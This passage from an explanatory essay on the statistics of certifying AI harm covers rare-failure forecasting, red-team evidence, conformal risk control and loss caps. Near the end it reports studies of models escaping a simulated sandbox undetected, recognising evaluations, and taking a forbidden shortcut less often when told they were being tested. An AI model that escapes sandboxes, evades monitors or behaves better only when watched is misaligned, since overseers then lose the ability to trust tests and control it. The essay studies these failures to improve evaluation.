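To study this last error, they ran an experiment in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts can't predict how well the attacks will work. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecasting method can solve this problem if the model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about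 its behaviour on rare ones. They did not establish that missing kinds of prompt caused the errors on WildChat, which a curved tail might also explain.

Their solution was to change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model directly to lower its risk. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, where an agent crossed a grid with rare traps, the new training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent only to perform well.

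A model can also become predictable by becoming worse. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

The results on real prompts were more modest. The first attempts on WildChat left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the improvements from those attempts. A gentler version kept the models answering normally, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

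This kind of training makes rare failures follow the pattern of common ones, so the assumption behind the forecast becomes more accurate. But the researchers tested it only on new examples of the kinds of input used in training. A dangerous kind of query missing from both the training and the test could still make the forecast far too low.

### Asking underwriters for the missing numbers

Experts might be able to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe when neither trials nor a fitted curve can supply them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a regular process for doing this for the most advanced AI systems. One group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have never happened, and insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them and commissions the next scenario.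 Each round covers more catastrophes, but the total still leaves out those that nobody has imagined.

Their precedent is a US government programme for terrorism insurance. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium over part of the city. The programme didn't ask how probable the attack was, so it is a precedent for only half of what AI underwriters would have to do.

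The mathematical model in *Dark Speculation* also assumes that the average loss per catastrophe is finite. This rules out a tail like the one Cirillo and Taleb found before they applied the cap, so the underwriters' estimates supply values for a mean already assumed to be finite.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is no sound basis for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from the records of similar drivers. Researchers can estimate how often large asteroids hit from thousands of small impacts and a physical relationship between size and frequency. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no established theory. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was 12%, at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate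 among experienced forecasters. For the engineer, a 100-fold error in the probability of a $100 million loss could mean adding $1,000 to the mean instead of $10.

Track records help little in deciding whom to believe. The essay compares a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, the perfect forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. An underwriter could therefore overestimate the probability of rare catastrophes a thousandfold for an entire career, and no one could tell from the results.

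The essay objects to using extinction forecasts in public policy but accepts that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. Its argument is weaker for AI failures that resemble events insurers already cover, such as a regional power cut, because past claims give underwriters some basis for estimating the cost and perhaps the frequency.

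## What a test record can certify about a system's expected harm

Expected harm is the probability that a use causes harm, multiplied by the average harm when it does. In the engineer's 10,000 trials, 1% caused a loss and each loss was $200, which gives an average of $2 per use. The trials can give a confidence interval for the probability of a loss without any assumption about the size of the losses, but they cannot give one for the average loss, because that is itself the mean of a quantity with no known upper bound.

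With 95% confidence, at most 1.18% of uses cause a loss. But only the 100 harmful trials contain information about severity. A more severe kind of failure could make up 3% of all harmful uses and still have a 5% chance of being absent from those 100. The Bahadur–Savage theorem applies to the 100 losses as well as to the whole record, so no analysis of them gives a useful upper bound on the average severity.

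*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, splits expected loss into three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure gets past the safeguards and causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. Suppose an automated customer-service agent attempts a wrong refund in 5% of requests, a check stops 90% of these attempts, and the rest cost $400 on average. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × $400, or $2 per request. Tests of the agent can bound the first factor, and attempts to defeat the check can bound the second, but neither can bound the cost of the worst refund. Srivastava treats misuse and harm from a system that works as intended separately from these failures, because a count of failures would miss both.

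### How much a clean test reveals about frequency

Many safety tests of AI models use a fixed set of prompts and count the harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, should change the odds that a model gives harmful answers at some rate p rather than at half that rate. If p is 1%, a clean result on n prompts is (0.99 ÷ 0.995)^n times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. After 138 clean prompts this ratio is about one half, so the odds of the higher rate halve.

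| Higher harm rate | Clean prompts for a twofold update | Clean prompts for a tenfold update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for both updates in the first row but for neither update in the other rows. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a twofold update is possible only for harm that occurs at a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000 or more. For rarer harm, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

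A single harmful answer can be much stronger evidence than a clean test. When the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, one harmful answer in 520 prompts roughly doubles the odds of that rate, while a clean result lowers them by about 0.3%. Kaur finds that the clean result becomes the stronger evidence when the higher rate is above about 1 in 750. At 1%, both results favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts on average.

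Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose their campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a laboratory has to run the campaign on a model it knows to be capable of the harm. Kaur found that almost no laboratories report the result.

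In Kaur's calculation, the evaluator accounts for severity by specifying how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release needlessly. If this ratio is 100 and the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%. Raising the ratio to 10,000 only doubles the number of prompts, but this assumes that the harm rate stays at 1%. If a more severe harm may also be rarer, the number of trials has to grow in proportion to the severity, as in the 3B/n rule for a clean record.

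### The finite-world objection

One might reply that severity always has a limit, because the world is finite. No accident can kill more than the 8 billion people alive. This is correct, and it means that the Bahadur–Savage theorem does not strictly apply to deaths. A valid finite upper bound exists, but it is far too high to be useful. After a million trials without a single death, the 95% upper bound is

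3 × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 24,000 expected deaths per trial.

This describes what the trials can rule out and is not a forecast. A system with a 1 in 334,000 chance of killing everyone on each use would have an expected toll of about 24,000 deaths per use, but it would still have a 5% chance of getting through a million trials without a death.

The same rule gives the number of clean trials needed to certify a more tolerable figure.

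| Expected deaths per use to certify | Clean trials needed with a cap of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 24 quadrillion |

At a thousand trials per second, the last row would take about 760,000 years.

As with a vending machine, knowledge of how a kettle works supports a much lower cap on deaths from a single use, perhaps ten in a house fire. With that cap, a million clean trials give an upper bound of 0.00003 expected deaths per use. A comparable cap is harder to defend for an AI system that can write and run software on other people's computers.

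Many systems also have a long list of rare faults, none of them especially costly. A self-driving car, for example, may meet thousands of odd situations, each with its own way of going wrong. Trials can still bound the expected loss from such faults, because the limit of 3/n applies to the combined frequency of all the faults that did not appear, however many there are. If no accident can cost more than $10 million, then 100 million trips without an accident bound the expected loss at 30 cents per trip.

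### The cap inside conformal risk control

Some procedures promise to keep expected loss below a chosen target without assuming a particular distribution. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed one for systems with an adjustable level of caution. The method requires that a more cautious setting never increases any loss. It then selects the least cautious setting for which

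n/(n + 1) × (average loss in the trials) + B/(n + 1) ≤ target.

Here B is a known cap on the loss. The second term comes from the next use, whose loss is not yet known. If the order of the n + 1 losses, including that one, carries no information, the next loss is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected value is their average. The method computes that average with B in place of the unknown loss.

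Suppose the engineer's system has such a setting, the target is $3 per use, and no loss can exceed $10,000. With 10,000 trials, the B term is about $1, so a setting with an average loss of $2 just qualifies. If the cap is $100 million instead, the B term is about $9,999 and no setting can qualify. The method then falls back on the most cautious setting. The theorem assumes that this setting never causes a loss above the target, and for many machines the only way known to guarantee that is to switch the machine off.

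The guarantee is for the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the trials, which is why the allowance for the cap is B/n here instead of the 3B/n of a 95% bound. The guarantee depends just as much on the cap being correct. If the engineer assumes a cap of $10,000 but the system is the mixture with the $100 million loss, that loss doesn't appear in the trials 90.5% of the time, and the method accepts the setting. The expected loss of the next use is then at least 0.905 × $1,002, or about $907, against a target of $3.

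In the applications that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested, the loss is capped by definition. One program marks the pixels that show a polyp in a medical image. Its loss is the fraction of the polyp's pixels that it misses, which cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 images, the cap adds only 0.001. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 0.0987 against a target of 0.1. The guarantee holds for missed pixels, but the harm to a patient whose polyp goes unnoticed has no such limit.

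Later versions of conformal risk control still require a cap on the loss. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) makes the method less wasteful for bounded losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses settings where more caution can increase some losses and the original method can fail, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. Its new proof for the ordinary case also uses the cap. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the guarantee to the average of the worst losses, which data alone also cannot bound without a cap.

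### Reweighted sampling and monitoring after release

An engineer who suspects that the danger lies in unusual conditions can test those conditions more often than they occur and reduce the weight of each result to match. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose storms affect 1 in 100,000 uses, and the engineer runs 10,000 trials, all in simulated storms, without a loss. With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of uses in storms cause a loss, or 3 in a billion of all uses. If each loss is capped at $100 million, storms then add at most 30 cents to the expected loss per use. The same number of loss-free trials in ordinary conditions would give a limit of $30,000.

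This is a large improvement, but it requires knowing how common storms are and that catastrophic losses occur only in storms. It also still requires the cap on losses, because the bound is 3 in a billion multiplied by the largest possible loss, and that product is infinite if losses have no limit.

Monitoring after release adds trials to the record, but those trials are run on real users. If losses are capped at $100 million, a million uses without a loss bring the upper bound on expected loss down to $300 per use. Monitoring can record the rare loss only after it occurs, so it cannot prevent the first catastrophe.

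Repairing faults as they come up does not solve the problem either. Suppose the engineer fixes the fault behind the $200 losses, repeats the 10,000 trials and finds no losses. The repair has lowered the expected loss by $2, but with losses capped at $100 million, the upper bound on the expected loss is still about $30,000.

A repair also changes the system, so the old record may no longer describe it. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent unintended orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $400 million and did not survive as an independent company. Years of uneventful trading with the previous version had set no limit on that loss. R-BED therefore ties each piece of evidence to the exact configuration that produced it and treats every repair as a new claim that needs its own tests.

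### Where a cap can come from

Physical limits are often the easiest to defend. A machine cannot release more energy than it stores or spill more chemical than its tank holds. But the cap on harm has to cover indirect damage too. A vending machine could start a fire, so a cap equal to the value of its stock would be far too low. The right cap depends on the building around the machine and the people inside.

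Restricted access can do the same for software. In one of Srivastava's examples, a server rejects any refund above a limit, which works because it does not depend on the AI agent's judgement. The limit also has to match the unit of loss. A limit of $500 per refund does not cap the loss from an afternoon of faulty refunds, since an agent that issues 1,000 refunds an hour for two hours can lose $1 million. R-BED calls for limits on the rate, scope and duration of a failure as well as its size.

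A contract can cap what one party pays. An insurer whose policies cover buildings for a total of $10 billion will never have to pay more than that, even if they all burn down, so its expected monthly payout has a finite upper bound. The cap doesn't limit the damage itself, and the owners or their neighbours bear any loss beyond what the policies cover. A certificate based on a liability limit should name the party whose loss it bounds.

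A safeguard that can fail gives only a conditional cap. Suppose a limiter blocks losses above $1,000, and the loss could reach $100 million if it fails. In 10,000 trials the system never attempts anything above $1,000, so such attempts occur in at most 0.03% of uses. The engineer then forces 2,995 such attempts, and the limiter stops them all, which bounds its failure rate at 0.1%. Together the two results bound the contribution of large losses at

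0.0003 × 0.001 × $100,000,000 = $30 per use.

Without the second set of tests, this bound would be $30,000. Each result has 95% confidence, so the combined bound has at least 90%. The combined bound is valid only if the forced attempts resemble those that would occur in use, and it still depends on the outer cap of $100 million.

Adding a second limiter may help less if both can fail for the same reason. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, they both fail 2% of the time only if their failures are independent. If the same power cut disables both, the figure could be as high as 10%. Srivastava uses the higher figure unless tests have shown the safeguards to be independent, and gives no credit to a safeguard for a serious risk until someone has measured how well it works. These rules are a proposal, and no study has yet tested whether they lead to better decisions.

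Monitors that stop a system mid-action provide a weaker basis for capping losses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one experiment, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor could see only the model's actions, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Such a monitor can make harm less frequent, but it cannot guarantee that no loss exceeds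 a given amount.

### How auditors limit each error

Auditors face the engineer's problem when they check a sample of invoices to bound the total error in a company's accounts. They solve it by using a maximum possible error for each item. If the books list a customer's debt at $500, the true value is at least zero, so the books overstate it by at most $500.

Auditors often sample individual dollars instead of invoices, so a $500 invoice is five times as likely to enter the sample as a $100 one. If the $500 invoice is really worth $400, each of its dollars counts as 20% wrong. No dollar can be more than 100% wrong, so the cap B is 1. When 300 sampled dollars contain no error, the 95% upper bound on the overstatement is 3/300, or 1% of the total. For accounts that total $10 million, that bound is about $100,000.

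The method works because each item's book value, known before the auditor draws the sample, limits how much that item can be overstated. The method does not protect against understatement. A bill that the books list at $500 could really be for $50,000, and a bill missing from the books cannot enter the sample. An engineer who tests for harm usually has the same problem as an auditor looking for understatement, because no recorded value limits the harm a failure can cause.

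### Evidence from inside a neural network

Besides testing a system, an engineer can examine how it works, for example by finding a fuse in a machine. For neural networks, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes using a network's internal calculations to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, without having to find an input that triggers it.

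The proposal starts with a detector, a second network that labels each output as catastrophic or not. The researchers describe the inputs by a probability distribution and estimate, layer by layer, how the internal values of the two networks vary. In the simplest version, they approximate the values in each layer by a normal distribution and pass its means and correlations on to the next. The last layer gives the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

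For example, suppose the detector responds only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active for 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small for trials to establish. But if one common cause activates all 20, the probability could be as high as 1%. The result therefore depends on how well the researchers understand how the features are connected, and it has no guaranteed coverage.

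The layer-by-layer method can lose information about such connections. The researchers give the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no answer in one layer, computes it again in the next, and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that hasn't kept information about where the first answer came from treats them as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% probability of agreement. At the time of writing, the methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

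Better methods of this kind could still establish probabilities too low for trials to establish. With a cap of 8 billion deaths, certifying one expected death per million uses requires showing that the probability of a catastrophe is at most about 1 in 8 quadrillion per use. No feasible number of trials can show that, but an argument about the system's structure might. These methods estimate only the probability of a catastrophe, so its severity has to come from another source.

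### Claims that do not need a cap

An engineer who has no defensible cap on losses can use the trials to certify several weaker claims instead of the expected loss. A stress scenario can add information about severity that is not in the record.

| Claim | Example for the engineer's system | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | At most 0.03% of uses cost more than $200 | How much those uses cost |
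| Quantile | At least 99.97% of uses cost $200 or less | The cost of the worst 0.03% |
| Capped mean | The average is at most $2.48 if every loss above $1,000 counts as $1,000 | The part of each loss above $1,000 |
| Stress scenario | A fire during a power cut would cost $40 million | How likely the fire is, and any worse scenario |

Each of the first three claims holds with 95% confidence for any distribution of non-negative losses. The exceedance probability and the quantile are the same finding stated in two ways.

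Some decisions require only one of these claims. If any loss above $1 million would bankrupt a company, it may care only about the probability of such a loss, because it cannot lose more than everything it has. An insurer that pays at most $1,000 per claim needs the capped mean. In both cases, somebody else bears the rest of the loss, so a regulator who acts for the public should not accept either claim as a substitute for expected harm.

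A stress scenario describes how severe a loss could be and does not require a probability. R-BED calls this loss the stressed loss and asks whether the organisation could withstand it. Srivastava requires at least one such scenario for every serious type of harm, however low the expected loss appears, because a ruinous outcome can remain possible even when the average is small. R-BED allows figures for the average of the worst losses only if they can be calculated from a defensible distribution.

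Multiplying the exceedance probability by the stressed loss gives a valid upper bound on the contribution of losses above $200 only if nothing worse than the stress scenario can happen. For the engineer, the product is 0.0003 × $40 million, or $12,000 per use. To use it as a bound, the engineer has to justify treating $40 million as the largest possible loss.

### A certificate for the 10,000 trials

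Suppose the engineer's system makes one payment per use, a wrong payment is the only harm it can cause, and the bank blocks any payment above $10,000. Gaffke's method then gives a 95% upper bound of about $5.02. A defensible certificate could read as follows.

> We ran 10,000 independent trials on inputs drawn at random from normal use. The system caused a loss of $200 in 100 trials and no loss in the others. The expected loss is at least $1.68 per use, and at most 0.03% of uses cause a loss above $200. Each of these two bounds has 95% confidence and doesn't require a limit on the size of a loss. If no use can cause a loss above $10,000, the expected loss is at most $5.02 per use, with 95% confidence. The $10,000 limit is based on the bank's payment controls, which the trials did not test. If a larger loss is possible, the trials provide no upper bound on the expected loss.

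The certificate contains three statements, each with a 5% chance of error, so the chance that all three are true is at least 85%. An employer who wants 95% confidence in all three together could ask for about 98.3% confidence in each, which would make the bounds somewhat looser.

The employer can also see from the wording how a different cap would change the upper bound. Each $10,000 added to the cap raises the bound by about $3. If the employer will accept a bound of at most $3 per use, the engineer needs about 31,000 trials with the same proportion of losses. A payment limit of $1,000, set before the trials, would have given a bound of $2.48 from the original 10,000. When rare losses dominate the bound, cutting the cap to a tenth lowers it as much as running ten times as many trials, and often costs much less.

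Published reports on AI models rarely contain enough information for a certificate of this kind. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. If a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful answers, the laboratory can at least report with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. This is more informative than reporting only that no harmful answers occurred, but it does not indicate how severe a harmful answer would be.

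### When trials do not represent use

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent draws from the conditions of actual use. If the test inputs come from a different distribution, the bound on frequency fails along with the bound on the mean. In Kaur's extreme case, a system is harmful on inputs that almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of its later use. No number of clean trials can bound the harm in use unless we know something about how the test distribution is related to the distribution in use.

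To see how large the difference can be, Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, prompts within a benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18, compared with 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, whereas the benchmarks imitate attackers, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

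Trials can also be correlated. Test designers often write many variants of one prompt, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. With 25 variants per group and a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same group, a standard correction reduces 10,000 trials to the equivalent of about 2,900 independent ones. For a clean record and a cap of $100 million, the correction would raise the upper bound from $30,000 to about $102,000, though it is only approximate for rare events.

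Another problem is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, that some of the properties oversight depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

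A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently, and there is still little evidence about the effect. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company published little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

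In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If a similar difference separated tests from real use, harm would be about five times as frequent in use as in the tests, and more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

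A cap enforced outside the model does not have this weakness, because the bank blocks any payment above $10,000 whether or not the model believes it is being tested. But if an engineer can no longer trust the trials, only the cap limits the expected loss. The upper bound then rises from about $5 to $10,000 per use, because the model might cause the largest possible loss every time.
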